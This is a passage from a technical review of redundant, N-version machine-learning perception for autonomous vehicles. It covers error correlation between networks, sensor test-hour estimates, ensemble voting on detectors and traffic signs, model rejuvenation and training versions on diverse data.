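Low correlation is easy to achieve with a bad network. A network that guesses at random among 26 letters makes errors uncorrelated with any other network's, but it corrects only one in 26 of the other network's mistakes. With five networks, Gottschalk and colleagues could reduce the average correlation to zero, but coverage was highest at a correlation of about 0.4 and fell as the correlation dropped further. Another penalty, aimed directly at the correlation, made it negative but improved reliability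 less.

### Five views of one digit

In the last experiment, the networks received different inputs. The 3D-MNIST data set contains handwritten digits as three-dimensional point clouds on a 16 × 16 × 16 grid, with 10,000 digits for training and 2,000 for testing. Gottschalk and colleagues rotated the digits about one axis by five fixed angles, picked at random from multiples of 20 degrees. They then flattened each rotated digit by adding up the points along the line of sight, much as an X-ray does. They trained each of five networks on a different view and tested it on that view alone, as if it had its own sensor.

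The next table compares this with five networks that all received the same image of a letter. The results are averages over 30 runs, and the last column gives the product of the five networks' error rates.

| Input and training | Average correlation | One network wrong, on average | All five wrong | All five wrong if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same letter, trained separately | 0.67 | 9% | 4% | 0.0006% |
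| Same letter, λ = 10 | 0.53 | 12% | 3% | 0.003% |
| Same letter, λ = 100 | 0.43 | 37% | 7% | 0.3% |
| Five views of a digit, trained separately | 0.24 | 25% | 3% | 0.1% |
| Five views of a digit, λ = 10 | 0.22 | 31% | 4% | 0.3% |
| Five views of a digit, λ = 100 | 0.15 | 65% | 12% | 8% |

Different views lowered the correlation far more than separate training data, a different architecture or a moderate penalty. All five networks had more than 40 per cent of an average network's errors in common when they saw the same image, but only about 12 per cent when each saw a different view. The penalty did not help here, because the individual networks lost more accuracy than the system gained from their differences.

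How much the views helped also depended on how the system combined the networks' answers. At least three of the five networks were right on 82 per cent of the digits, which is no better than the best single view. Adding up the probabilities that the networks assigned to each digit raised accuracy to 89 per cent. On the letters, the same method raised accuracy only from 91 to 92 per cent.

Joint errors were still about 30 times as frequent as they would be if the subsystems failed independently. When failures are rare, a correlation of 0.24 means that two subsystems fail together about a quarter as often as one of them fails. The engineers in the opening example could reduce their 300 million trials to about 72 million, still far more than the 30,000 they would need if failures were independent. Gottschalk and colleagues conclude that even the lowest correlation they observed would reduce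 the required data by at most a factor of ten.

Nobody trained five networks on the same view of the 3D digits, so some of the drop in correlation from letters to digits may come from the change of task. The digits were harder and had much less training data, and a single network was wrong almost three times as often as on the letters. Each network also learned from its own view, so the experiment varied the training data and the input together and cannot separate their effects.

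### From digits to cameras, radar and lidar

The projections show that a second direction can supply information that the first has lost. A digit that looks like a thin line from the side may be easy to read from the front. Correlation persists, however, because a 4 written like a 9 is ambiguous from most directions.

Real sensors could fail more independently than this, because they work by different physical principles. Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors point out that radar works well in bad weather but may react to irrelevant metal objects, which are unlikely to confuse a camera. Fog, heavy rain and snow affect cameras and lidar differently. The camera may miss a car, while particles in the air may reflect the lidar's light and make it report an object that does not exist. Digit classification does not involve missed or nonexistent objects, since every image contains exactly one digit.

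Nothing in the digit experiment could disturb all five views at once, but many things can disturb all of a car's sensors at once. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) accepts that radar can stand in for a camera blinded by the sun, but lists faults for which redundancy may not be enough. Software can freeze or delay the data before the car combines them. A calibration fault can shift the positions a sensor reports while the sensor still appears healthy. Bad weather can combine with wear or a displaced sensor to produce errors that look like ordinary clutter.

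The correlation may also change as systems improve. The digit networks failed on a quarter of their inputs, and a car's perception must fail far less often. In the earlier example of two reactor channels that face a rare, difficult kind of demand, the correlation between failures is 0.41. It rises to 0.50 if both channels become perfect on ordinary demands, because only the difficult demands still cause failures. Gottschalk and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not carry over directly to cameras, radar and lidar. Their value of 0.24 is not an estimate for a real car, though the experiment is good evidence against assuming independence.

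### Test hours for three sensors

Berk, Kroll and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors*, calculated how dependence between sensors changes how much test driving is needed. In their example, three identical sensors scan the road 20 times a second, and the system errs when at least two of them err in the same scan. The target is at most one system error in ten million hours.

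To demonstrate the target rate of 10⁻⁷ errors per hour, a single sensor would need 19.2 million hours of driving without an error. This figure is 1.92, rather than 3, divided by the target rate, because the Bayesian method combines the test result with a prior assumption about the error rate. With three sensors, the required hours depend on the correlation between them. The row for 0.24 applies the paper's model to the correlation of the digit views.

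| Correlation between sensor errors | Error-free test hours needed per sensor |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40 |
| 0.0001 | 5,900 |
| 0.24 | about 10 million |
| 1 | 19.2 million |

If the sensors err independently, forty hours of testing are enough, because each sensor may then err once every 20 hours and two such errors would hardly ever fall within the same twentieth of a second. The result is fragile for the same reason. A correlation of 0.0001, at which a second sensor also errs in only one of every 10,000 errors, raises the test effort almost 150-fold.

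The very short scan also makes the independent case look better than it is, because a car usually ignores an error that lasts for a single scan, and longer errors are more likely to overlap. In *Absicherung der Umfeldwahrnehmung von hoch- und vollautomatisierten Fahrzeugen*, Berk, Schubert and colleagues (2018) used half a second instead, with a stricter target of one error in a billion hours. Three independent sensors with a two-out-of-three vote would then need about 1,000 test hours each, while testing the system as a whole would take about two billion hours.

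Berk and colleagues expect only weak dependence between radar, camera and lidar, because the sensors measure in different ways. They present this as a plausible assumption and call for research to measure the dependence. They warn that a camera may be of little use at night, or a lidar when it is dirty. If the camera detects nothing and the vote still requires two of the three sensors, the system misses an object whenever the radar or the lidar misses it. At the error rate that 1,000 test hours can support, the system would miss something about three times in 1,000 hours, which is three million times the target rate.

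### Estimates from real vehicles

Measuring sensor errors on the road is expensive because someone has to establish what was really there. Berk and colleagues proposed estimating the error rates from agreement between the sensors. The method divides time into short steps and records which sensors report an object in a given area. Three sensors can produce eight patterns of reports. A statistical model finds the error rates that best explain how often each pattern occurs. For example, if two sensors keep reporting an object and the third does not, the third has probably missed it.

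*Validating an Approach to Assess Sensor Perception Reliabilities without Ground Truth* (2021) tested the method on real data from five sensors with overlapping fields of view. High-resolution lidar and human labelling supplied the correct answers. The estimated reliabilities were inexact but of the same order of magnitude as the true ones. Kryda, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Redundant Sensor-Based Perception Sensor Reliability Estimation from Field Tests without Reference Truth*, applied a similar procedure to driving data from Waymo, a developer of self-driving cars. Their estimates were close but not robust to changes in the parameters.

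These tests concern the reliability of individual sensors, where an error of a factor of two or three may be tolerable. The method has a more basic weakness for joint failures, because if all the sensors miss a pedestrian, they produce the same pattern as an empty road. Engineers can then infer the joint miss only from the model's assumptions about how the errors depend on one another, which are what they wanted to check.

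## Several cameras or several models on a simulated car

Joint misses are easy to count in a simulator, because the software that draws the scene also has the position of every car and pedestrian. Nagao and Machida used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, to compare extra cameras with extra models on the same car. They mounted five cameras in a row at the front, one in the centre and the others 30 and 60 centimetres to either side. Each camera took 2,000 images during a drive through one of CARLA's towns.

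To test input diversity, Nagao and Machida ran one small object detector, YOLOv8n, on one to five of the views. To test model diversity, they ran one to five different detectors on the centre view alone. Both series start with YOLOv8n on the centre view. They did not test several models on several views.

### Counting objects instead of images

Image-level coverage and certainty count a version as wrong about the whole image if it makes one mistake, even though a street scene contains many objects. Nagao and Machida give the example of an image with a person, a bike and a dog. Both versions find the person, only one finds the bike, and neither finds the dog. Neither version gets the whole image right, so both image-level measures are 0. Counted by object, coverage is 2/3 because two of the three objects are found by at least one version, and certainty is 1/3 because one is found by both.

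The general definition also has to include false boxes, which match no real object. For each image, let O be the set of all real objects and all false boxes. The error set Eᵢ contains the objects that version i misses and the false boxes it draws. A box matches an object if it has the right class and overlaps the object's true box by at least 0.5, where the overlap is again the shared area divided by the total area. Then

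coverage = 1 − average of |E₁ ∩ E₂ ∩ …| / |O|

certainty = 1 − average of |E₁ ∪ E₂ ∪ …| / |O|.

The average runs over all images, and an image with no objects and no boxes counts as fully correct.

Nagao and Machida state that the reliability of any vote must lie between these two values. No vote can correct the versions when all are wrong about an object, or discard their answer when all are right. This holds for rules that choose among the versions' boxes, but a rule that averages boxes could exceed the upper limit. Suppose a pedestrian's true box is 10 pixels wide, and one version places it 4 pixels too far left and the other 4 pixels too far right. Each box overlaps the true one by only 0.43 and counts as wrong, but the average of the two matches the true box exactly.

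A detector that draws many false boxes can raise coverage without finding any more objects. If one version in the example also mistakes a shadow for a pedestrian, O has four members. The dog is still the only one that both versions get wrong, so coverage rises from 2/3 to 3/4, while certainty falls from 1/3 to 1/4.

### Coverage rose, but votes did not always improve

Coverage and certainty require no vote, but a car needs one set of boxes to act on. Nagao and Machida combined the boxes by three rules that Casado-García and Heras describe in *Ensemble Methods for Object Detection*. All three first group overlapping boxes of the same class. The *affirmative* rule keeps every group, the *consensus* rule keeps groups to which a majority of versions contributed, and the *unanimous* rule keeps only groups to which all versions contributed. Casado-García and Heras expect the affirmative rule to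 miss fewer objects but keep every version's false boxes, and the unanimous rule to miss more objects but keep fewer false boxes. The consensus rule usually offers a better compromise.

The combined boxes are then scored by *mean average precision* (mAP), which is standard for detectors. The calculation ranks the boxes in each class by confidence and, at each box that matches a real object, takes the share of boxes so far that are right. The average of these shares, with a zero for every missed object, is the average precision for that class, and mAP is the mean over all classes. For example, if there are two cars and a detector draws three boxes, of which the first and third are right, the shares are 1 and 2/3, and the average precision is 0.83.

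The table gives the results, with mAP under the affirmative rule.

| Number of versions | Views: coverage | Views: certainty | Views: mAP | Models: coverage | Models: certainty | Models: mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.806 | 0.806 | 0.522 | 0.806 | 0.806 | 0.522 |
| 2 | 0.845 | 0.767 | 0.436 | 0.904 | 0.725 | 0.580 |
| 3 | 0.867 | 0.739 | 0.434 | 0.932 | 0.700 | 0.584 |
| 4 | 0.886 | 0.704 | 0.406 | 0.950 | 0.667 | 0.588 |
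| 5 | 0.903 | 0.687 | 0.387 | 0.956 | 0.628 | 0.563 |

Five views cut the average share of errors common to all versions from 19.4 to 9.7 per cent, and five models cut it to 4.4 per cent. But each added view lowered the mAP of the combined boxes. With five views, mAP was 0.387 under the affirmative rule, 0.374 under consensus and 0.308 under the unanimous rule, compared with 0.522 for the centre view alone.

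Extra models did better, but the size of the gain depends on the baseline. RetinaNet, one of the five detectors, scored 0.588 on its own, the same as four models under the affirmative rule. Only four models under consensus did clearly better, with 0.609. That peak is partly due to how Nagao and Machida define a majority. They keep a group if at least half of the versions contributed to it, so a system of four needs only two versions to agree, while a system of five needs three. Casado-García and Heras require more than half.

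Nagao and Machida also tested all 21 pairs and 35 trios from a pool of seven detectors on the centre view. Detectors with different architectures covered more errors than members of one family, such as the three YOLO models. Across the trios, coverage correlated with mAP at 0.72 under the affirmative rule and 0.61 under consensus. Certainty correlated with mAP only under the unanimous rule, at 0.47. Nagao and Machida therefore recommend the affirmative or consensus rule for systems with high coverage and the unanimous rule for those with high certainty. However, the unanimous rule scored below the affirmative rule in all 56 combinations, so there is little reason in their data to choose it. It might still suit a system in which false alarms are very harmful.

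High coverage did not guarantee a good score either. FCOS and SSD had the highest coverage of any pair but scored 0.551 under the affirmative rule, less than FCOS alone (0.570). Nagao and Machida advise choosing a third model that has low certainty with both of the others. RT-DETR, the best addition to FCOS and SSD, fits this advice. But YOLOv5n raised coverage less than YOLOv11n did (to 0.937 instead of 0.941), even though it has lower certainty with both FCOS and SSD.

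### The same street from 60 centimetres away

The comparison put the side cameras at a disadvantage, so the falling scores do not show that extra cameras are useless. Nagao and Machida used the objects visible to the centre camera as the ground truth for all five views. By this standard, the detector scored 0.394 and 0.385 on the two inner side views and 0.206 and 0.243 on the outer ones. Moving a camera 60 centimetres further left would hardly make a street that much harder to recognise. Nagao and Machida attribute the drop to objects that appear displaced or partly hidden in the side views.

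Displacement alone could explain much of it. Casado-García and Heras also combine boxes from altered copies of one image, but they first move each box back to its position in the original. Nagao and Machida describe no such conversion between camera views. If they compared the boxes as they were, a detector could correctly recognise an object in a side camera's image and still be counted as wrong, because the object appears at a different position in the centre camera's image.

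How often this would happen depends on the width of the object. If two cameras point in the same direction, switching from one to the other shifts an object in the image as much as moving the object sideways by the distance between the cameras. Two boxes of equal size overlap by at least 0.5 only if the shift is no more than a third of their width. For a box from an outer camera to count as right, the object would have to be at least 1.8 metres wide, about the width of a car. For the inner cameras, the minimum is 0.9 metres. A pedestrian half a metre wide would count as missed in all four side views, and each box around the pedestrian would count as a false detection.

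A vote would then treat one pedestrian as several. The affirmative rule would keep the false boxes, and the unanimous rule would discard the pedestrian. Coverage could be too low or too high. If only a side camera found an object, its displaced box would not count as a detection. But if the centre camera had already found everything the side camera found, the side camera's displaced boxes would still raise coverage, as the shadow did in the earlier example. Suppose the centre camera finds four of five objects and the side camera finds the same four, but with two of the boxes displaced. O then has seven members, only one of them a common error, and coverage rises from 0.80 to 0.86 even though the side camera has found no new objects.

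The image-level figures provide a partial check, because a false box can never make a version right about a whole image. With five views, image-level coverage rose from 0.689 to 0.742, so on about 106 of the 2,000 images at least one side view had no errors while the centre view had some. Five models raised it to 0.771, a gain of about 164 images. With two versions, adding a camera gave slightly higher coverage than adding a model (0.713 against 0.710) and kept certainty higher (0.655 against 0.584). Different views therefore corrected some errors, and the large advantage of a second model in the object-level figures may be partly due to its false boxes. It may also reflect real gains in crowded scenes, where no version gets everything right.

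The measured effect of changing the input therefore also includes an effect of how the boxes were compared. Because CARLA tracks each object's identity, a new test could match objects by identity instead of by their position in the centre image.

Even with better matching, the cameras' images would be very similar. The outer two cameras are 1.2 metres apart, so their lines of sight to an object 20 metres ahead differ by less than four degrees, whereas the directions in the handwritten-digit experiment were multiples of 20 degrees. Cameras this close together and of the same type are also affected by the same glare, fog and darkness. CARLA can simulate different weather and times of day, but Nagao and Machida do not report results for each condition, so their figures do not show whether the extra views still help when visibility is poor.

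### Driving with damaged models

Detection scores also don't measure whether a car would crash. In *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety through N-version Machine Learning Systems* (2024), Wen, Mendonça and colleagues used up to three detectors to guide a simulated car following another vehicle on a single-lane road in CARLA. The detectors were the small, medium and large variants of YOLOv5, and all received the same camera data. Wen and colleagues assumed that the sensors always work and damaged the models by inserting random values into randomly chosen layers of a network, to imitate the effects of radiation, memory corruption or an attack. In one example, a damaged model filled the image with false bounding boxes.

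With three models, the car used a detection only if at least two agreed on the class and their boxes overlapped by more than 0.8. With two models, both had to agree. Without agreement, the car kept its current speed and steering. Wen and colleagues ran each combination ten times. Where the table gives a range, they tested more than one combination of that kind.

| Models running | Runs with a collision, out of 10 | Share of frames in collision | Average frame of first collision |
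|---|---|---|---|
| One healthy | 0 | 0% | – |
| One damaged | 9 | 71–77% | 89–119 |
| Two healthy | 0 | 0% | – |
| One healthy, one damaged | 6–7 | 55–63% | 64–66 |
| Two damaged | 9 | 81% | 64 |
| Three healthy | 0 | 0% | – |
| Two healthy, one damaged | 0 | 0% | – |
| One healthy, two damaged | 5–7 | 29–33% | 272–335 |
| Three damaged | 8 | 57% | 187 |

With one of its three models damaged, the car did not crash in any of the 20 runs. At 95 per cent confidence, this only rules out a collision probability above about 14 per cent, and all the runs used the same short route. With two of the three models damaged, the car crashed in most runs, but much later than when one damaged model drove it alone.

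The results for pairs of models are more worrying. A car with one healthy and one damaged model crashed less often than a car with only a damaged model, but its crashes happened earlier. The two models disagreed about the vehicle ahead, so the voter gave no output, and the car kept driving and hit the vehicle. Machida's revised definition of reliability counts a withheld answer as safe, but here it led to a crash.

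The study does not isolate the effect of input diversity, because every model received the same input. It does not show a benefit from model diversity either. The car never crashed with a single healthy model, so correcting ordinary recognition errors by vote could not have lowered the collision count. Three identical copies of one model might have handled damage to one copy just as well, since the two intact copies would always have agreed.

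### Restoring models during a drive

A majority vote protects the car only while most of the models are intact. In *Multi-version Machine Learning and Rejuvenation for Resilient Perception in Safety-critical Systems* (2025), Wen, Mendonça and colleagues therefore added *rejuvenation*, which restores a model, for example by reloading it from a safe place in memory. The system restores one model at a time on a fixed schedule, even when it has detected no fault, because a damaged model may keep producing plausible output.

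The experiment used three YOLOv5 variants on eight routes in four CARLA towns, with five runs of about 30 seconds per route. On average, a model became damaged after 8 seconds and stopped working after 16 seconds. Every 3 seconds the system restored one model, with a two-thirds probability of giving priority to a damaged one, and each restoration took half a second on average. The car had no collisions in 40 runs with this schedule, but without it the car crashed in 33 of 40 runs and spent an average of 34 per cent of the frames in collision.

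On one route, the 2025 study also varied how often the system restored a model. The car crashed in none of five runs with a restoration every 3 seconds, in one at 5 seconds, in two at 7 and in three at 9. Without scheduled restoration, it crashed in four of five. The trend is plausible, but five runs per setting are too few to identify a safe interval.

Damage also occurred far sooner in these drives than in Wen and colleagues' mathematical model in the same paper, which assumes an average of 1,523 seconds, or about 25 minutes. In their calculations, restoring one AI model every five minutes raised reliability from 0.903 to 0.953 for three versions and from 0.944 to 0.967 for two. Two versions are more reliable than three in these calculations because they are allowed to withhold an answer when they disagree. Wen and colleagues warn that this advantage disappears where withholding an answer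 is unsafe, as it was for the pairs in the 2024 driving test.

Restoring a model removes damage but leaves the errors it learned in training. Wen and colleagues measured such errors on German traffic signs with three intact networks of different architectures. On average, 37 per cent of the errors made by the less accurate network in a pair were shared by the other. Different inputs might correct some of these errors, but the 2025 study kept the camera views the same and varied only the state of the models and the restoration schedule.

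### Weighted votes on traffic signs

A simple majority vote gives every version equal weight and treats every error as equally bad. Gao, Wen and Machida (2025), in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, give more weight to networks that make fewer dangerous errors. Their system passes the same image of a sign to three networks, AlexNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0. They gave each possible confusion a severity score of 0 if it is harmless (reading a pedestrian crossing sign as a school crossing), 1 if it is minor, and 10 if it could cause a serious accident (reading a speed limit of 30 as 80).

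Gao and colleagues weight each network in inverse proportion to its risk, which is its average severity score per image, with 0 for a correct answer. They calculated the weights on half of a German test set of 12,630 images, which gave 0.126 for AlexNet, 0.301 for VGG16 and 0.573 for EfficientNetB0, and tested the system on the other half.

Since EfficientNetB0 has more than half of the total weight, a weighted vote on the labels alone always follows it, and the other two networks cannot change the result. *Weighted soft voting* avoids this by multiplying each network's probabilities by its weight and adding them up. Suppose EfficientNetB0 gives a speed limit of 70 a probability of 0.55 and a limit of 20 a probability of 0.45, while the other two networks each give 70 a probability of 0.1 and 20 a probability of 0.9. The limit of 20 then wins by 0.64 to 0.36.

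On unaltered images, weighted soft voting was right 98.40 per cent of the time and made 11 severe errors. EfficientNetB0 alone was right 98.13 per cent of the time and made 17 severe errors. A simple majority vote was right 97.88 per cent of the time and also made 17. On a second random split of the data, weighted soft voting made 14 severe errors and EfficientNetB0 made 16, so soft voting has a small advantage on unaltered images.

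Gao and colleagues then altered the images to mislead the networks. A weak attack, which changes the pixels slightly in a single step, made little difference. A stronger one, which changes them over ten steps, had a severe effect, even though no pixel value could change by more than 0.03.

| System under the stronger attack | Correct | Severe errors |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet alone | 46.9% | 539 |
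| VGG16 alone | 56.8% | 195 |
| EfficientNetB0 alone | 55.5% | 118 |
| Majority vote | 61.7% | 338 |
| Weighted vote on labels | 60.7% | 62 |
| Weighted soft vote | 62.2% | 48 |

The majority vote had almost three times as many severe errors as EfficientNetB0 alone. One likely reason is that it used AlexNet's answer whenever all three networks disagreed, and AlexNet was the most dangerous of the three. The weighted soft vote was the safest system, although it still misread more than a third of the signs.

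The soft vote's advantage over EfficientNetB0 is probably smaller than the table suggests. The weighted vote on labels matched EfficientNetB0 exactly on the unaltered images, as expected. Their results differ under attack, so Gao and colleagues apparently tested the single networks and the combined system on different altered images. If the label vote still followed EfficientNetB0 under attack, its row in the table shows how EfficientNetB0 performed on the combined system's images. In that case, the soft vote gained only 1.5 percentage points over EfficientNetB0 and avoided 14 severe errors rather than 70.

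The three networks had learned from the same training set and received the same image each time. The gain, whatever its exact size, therefore came from combining different architectures and from the weighting, not from input diversity.

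## Training redundant versions on different data

Networks that learn from the same photographs can share errors even if their architectures differ. During training, a network adjusts its internal settings until its answers match the labels, so its errors depend heavily on the training data. If the data shows stop signs only in daylight, the network may miss them at night. If the people who labelled the images often confused two speed limits, the network may confuse them too. If one kind of sign appears only in front of trees, the network may learn to recognise the trees instead of the sign.

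Machida counts different training data as a source of model diversity. After training, the data affect the system only through the finished model, and his α measures how much two models' error sets overlap, regardless of why the models differ. His Laboratory for System Dependability also lists training sets, alongside algorithms, software libraries and settings, as ways to produce different models. Gains that other authors report from diverse training data do not show that a second camera would help.

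### Four ways to vary the training data

Developers can make training sets differ in several ways, and each leaves the versions with some weaknesses in common.

| Method | What each version learns from | What the versions may still share |
|---|---|---|
| Random subsets | A random part of one collection | Gaps and consistent labelling errors in that collection |
| Separate collections | Images from a different place or team | Ignorance of events too rare for any collection |
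| Different emphasis | One collection, with more weight on night scenes or on images that other versions misread | Ignorance of conditions missing from the collection |
| Disagreement on unlabelled images | The same labelled images, with a penalty for agreeing on unfamiliar ones | Ignorance of conditions missing from both sets of images |

In *NV-DNN*, Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2019) varied the training process, the network and the training data to compare how each affected the errors that redundant networks share. They expected independently trained networks to seldom err on the same test images. On handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, combining such networks made the system more tolerant of errors, and independent training data reduced shared errors the most.

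This agrees with the letter experiment of Gottschalk and colleagues. In that experiment, however, the pairs trained on separate data jointly misread as many letters as the other pairs, because each network was less accurate. A method can therefore make errors differ the most without making the system more reliable.

### Voting after faulty training

In 2021, Chan, Narayanan and colleagues studied the opposite case, in which all versions learn from the same bad data, in *Understanding the Resilience of Neural Network Ensembles against Faulty Training Data*. They damaged training sets by mislabelling random images, duplicating images or deleting them, then trained seven network architectures on the same damaged set and took a majority vote. The table compares the accuracy of the vote with that of the best single network when the damage affected 30 per cent of the images.

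| Training data | Digits: vote | Digits: best network | CIFAR-10: vote | CIFAR-10: best network | Traffic signs: vote | Traffic signs: best network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 98.79% | 99.00% | 90.28% | 92.77% | 92.40% | 94.74% |
| Duplicated images | 98.75% | 98.96% | 86.93% | 84.57% | 92.02% | 93.21% |
| Deleted images | 98.68% | 97.05% | 82.02% | 79.35% | 88.26% | 86.43% |
| Wrong labels | 97.62% | 95.29% | 79.93% | 72.69% | 91.61% | 89.02% |

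The vote was worse than the best network on all three tasks with undamaged data, but better on all three with deleted or mislabelled images. On the mislabelled traffic signs, it made about a quarter fewer errors than the best network. A designer might also fail to pick the best network in advance, because the networks that were most accurate with undamaged data were not always the most accurate with damaged data.

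Chan and colleagues give the example of a 70 km/h sign. When 30 per cent of the training labels were wrong, one network classified it as a right-hand curve, but four of the seven classified it correctly. When 50 per cent were wrong, four networks misclassified the sign, but they gave different wrong answers, so the system could at least detect the problem.

Random label errors are a favourable case for voting because they do not push all the networks towards the same wrong answer. If the annotators had consistently labelled 70 signs as 20 signs, all seven networks would probably have learned the same confusion. Versions trained on images labelled by different annotators might then have disagreed.

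Adding more networks also brought diminishing returns. Chan and colleagues measured how much more the networks' answers varied when the vote was wrong than when it was right, since a larger difference makes errors easier to detect. Going from three networks to five increased this difference more than going from five to seven, although the networks they added last were the least resilient.

After 30 per cent of the CIFAR-10 images were deleted, the networks had the most difficulty with cats, which they often misclassified as dogs or frogs. The same combination of networks tended to fail on cats. Chan and colleagues suggest adding specialists trained on extra examples of such difficult classes.

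### Specialised models and a choice between them

*Safety-Relevant AI-Based System Robustification with Neural Network Ensembles* (Aldomà, Brando and colleagues, 2024) presents a design from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center that combines specialist models with a way of choosing between them. The first model learns from all the training images. A second network, called a *meta-classifier*, learns to predict whether that model will read a given image correctly. If the meta-classifier's score is above a threshold of at least 0.9, the system uses the first model's answer. Otherwise the image goes to a second model, which learned only from the training images that the first meta-classifier rejected. This model has its own meta-classifier, and a third model learns from the images that both meta-classifiers rejected. If the third model's meta-classifier also rejects an image, the system gives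 no answer and the car can take a precaution such as slowing down.

The next table follows 12,630 German traffic signs through the system.

| Model | Images that reached it | Images it answered | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 12,630 | 7,358 | 6,658 | 700 |
| Model 2 | 5,272 | 1,309 | 1,148 | 161 |
| Model 3 | 3,963 | 430 | 288 | 142 |

The system was right on 64.1 per cent of the signs, was wrong on 7.9 per cent and gave no answer on 28.0 per cent. Model 1 alone would have been right on 62.5 per cent and wrong on 37.5 per cent. Most of the reduction in errors therefore came from withholding answers. If Model 3 had to answer every image that reached it, the system would be right on 67.3 per cent, less than five percentage points more than Model 1 alone. Specialisation made some contribution, since Model 2 correctly answered 996 images that Model 1 would have misclassified.

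The models were very small, and the gain may not carry over to better ones. In the experiment by Chan and colleagues, the best network correctly classified 94.74 per cent of signs from the same collection. A model that accurate would leave few rejected images for training a specialist.

The design also lacks the main safeguard of a vote, because only one model provides the answer for each image and no other can overrule it. The first meta-classifier wrongly let Model 1 answer in 700 cases, which account for most of the system's 1,003 errors. The meta-classifiers and the models were trained on the same collection, so both could fail on a sign missing from it.

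### Training versions to disagree

In 2022 two groups tried to produce different versions from a single labelled dataset. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) use the example of a classifier for cows and camels. Suppose every cow in the training set stands on grass and every camel on sand. A network can fit this data perfectly by recognising either the animal or the background. Networks tend to learn the simplest cue available, so if the first network learns the background, a second one trained the same way probably will too. Both will then mistake a cow on sand for a camel.

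Their method, DivDis, requires extra unlabelled images, some of which show cows on sand or camels on grass. So does D-BAT, a similar method that Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues proposed in *Agree to Disagree* (2022). Both methods train all versions to fit the labelled images but penalise them for agreeing on the unlabelled ones.

D-BAT trains one network in the usual way and then a second one with an added penalty. If p is the probability that network 1 assigns to "cow" and q the probability that network 2 assigns to it, the penalty for each unlabelled image is

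−log[p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q].

The expression in brackets is the probability that the two networks would disagree if each picked its answer at random with those probabilities. Suppose the image shows a cow on sand, and network 1, which relies on the background, gives "cow" a probability of 0.1. The training does not use the label "cow" for this image. If network 2 also gives "cow" 0.1, the expression is 0.18 and the penalty is 1.71. If network 2 gives "cow" 0.9, the expression is 0.82 and the penalty is only 0.20. Network 2 cannot reverse all of network 1's answers, because it would then misclassify the labelled cows on grass. It has to find another cue that fits the labelled images, such as the shape of the animal.

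DivDis instead penalises the *mutual information* between two versions, which measures how much the answers of one reveal about the answers of the other:

Σ P(a, b) log[P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))].

Here P(a, b) is the share of unlabelled images on which the first version answers a and the second answers b. P(a) is the share on which the first answers a, and P(b) is the share on which the second answers b. Suppose the unlabelled images show equal numbers of cows and camels on each background. Two versions that both rely on the background always agree, and their mutual information is log 2, or 0.69. If one relies on the background and the other on the animal, they agree on half the images, as two unrelated versions would, and their mutual information is zero.

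Both methods worked well when the training data contained a strong misleading cue. Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on photographs of birds, using training images in which every waterbird appeared against water and every land bird against land. In the worst-performing combination of bird and background, DivDis was right 82.4 per cent of the time. An ordinary pair of networks scored 34.8 per cent, and choosing the better of the two raised this only to 36.0 per cent. Pagliardini and colleagues trained networks on digits whose colour indicated the correct answer, then tested them on digits in random colours. Networks trained in the ordinary way scored 12.3 per cent, and those trained with D-BAT scored 90.2 per cent.

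D-BAT's results under more natural changes were mixed. When recognising tumours in tissue images from an unfamiliar hospital, it raised accuracy from 80.3 to 93.1 per cent with unlabelled images from the test data, and to 88.8 per cent with unlabelled images from a different hospital. On photographs of everyday objects in an unfamiliar style, it scored 51.1 per cent and ordinary training scored 50.4, a difference within the margin of error.

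These scores are for the better of two versions, which the researchers identified using labelled images. DivDis usually needed 16 labels from the new conditions to do this, and a redundant system in operation has no such labels. If one version recognises the animal and the other the background, at least one of them is right about the cow on sand, but with no majority, the system can use their disagreement only as a warning.

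Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) later found in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* that both methods depend heavily on the choice of unlabelled images. D-BAT worked best when the cue was misleading in all of them, and DivDis when it was misleading in half. With other mixtures, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points. This is partly because D-BAT penalises agreement on every unlabelled image, even where the background indicates the right animal. A developer who does not know which cue is misleading cannot easily check the mixture.

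The choice of architecture and earlier training also mattered, and the second-best choice performed up to 20 percentage points worse than the best. Training more than two versions brought no meaningful improvement, even though Benoit and colleagues assumed the system could always pick the best version.

### Scarce data and rare events

Training each version on only part of the data makes it less accurate. In the experiment by Chan and colleagues, removing 30 per cent of the training images raised the best network's error rate from 5.3 to 13.6 per cent on traffic signs and from 7.2 to 20.7 per cent on CIFAR-10.

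Suppose a developer can train two equally accurate versions either both on all the traffic signs or each on a different 70 per cent of them. The probability that both fail is the error rate multiplied by α. With the smaller sets, the error rate is 2.6 times as high, so the pair becomes more reliable only if α falls by more than 61 per cent, for instance from 0.7 to below 0.27.

Random splitting can also leave a version with no examples of a rare event. If a developer randomly splits a collection containing three photographs of a fallen traffic light into two halves, there is a one in four chance that all three land in the same half.

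Separate collections avoid splitting the data, but they cost more and can all miss the same event. Suppose a fallen traffic light appears in one image in a million, three teams collect 200,000 images each, and one example is enough to learn from. Each team has an 18 per cent chance of recording the event. A majority vote can handle it correctly only if at least two teams have recorded it, which has a 9 per cent chance of happening. If the teams pooled their images and trained every version on all 600,000, the chance that all the versions learn it would be 45 per cent.

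If the system acts on a warning from any single version, training each version on a separately collected dataset works as well as training them all on the pooled data, because only one team needs to have collected a relevant example. Separate collection is most useful when something is rare in one place and common in another, such as horizontal traffic lights.

### Many cheap versions

Training another network takes computing time but little human work. *New Wine in an Old Bottle* (Gujarati, Gopalakrishnan and Pattabiraman, 2020) therefore argues that the old objection to N-version programming, the cost of writing each program, does not apply to machine learning. A system could run hundreds of versions and become much more reliable.

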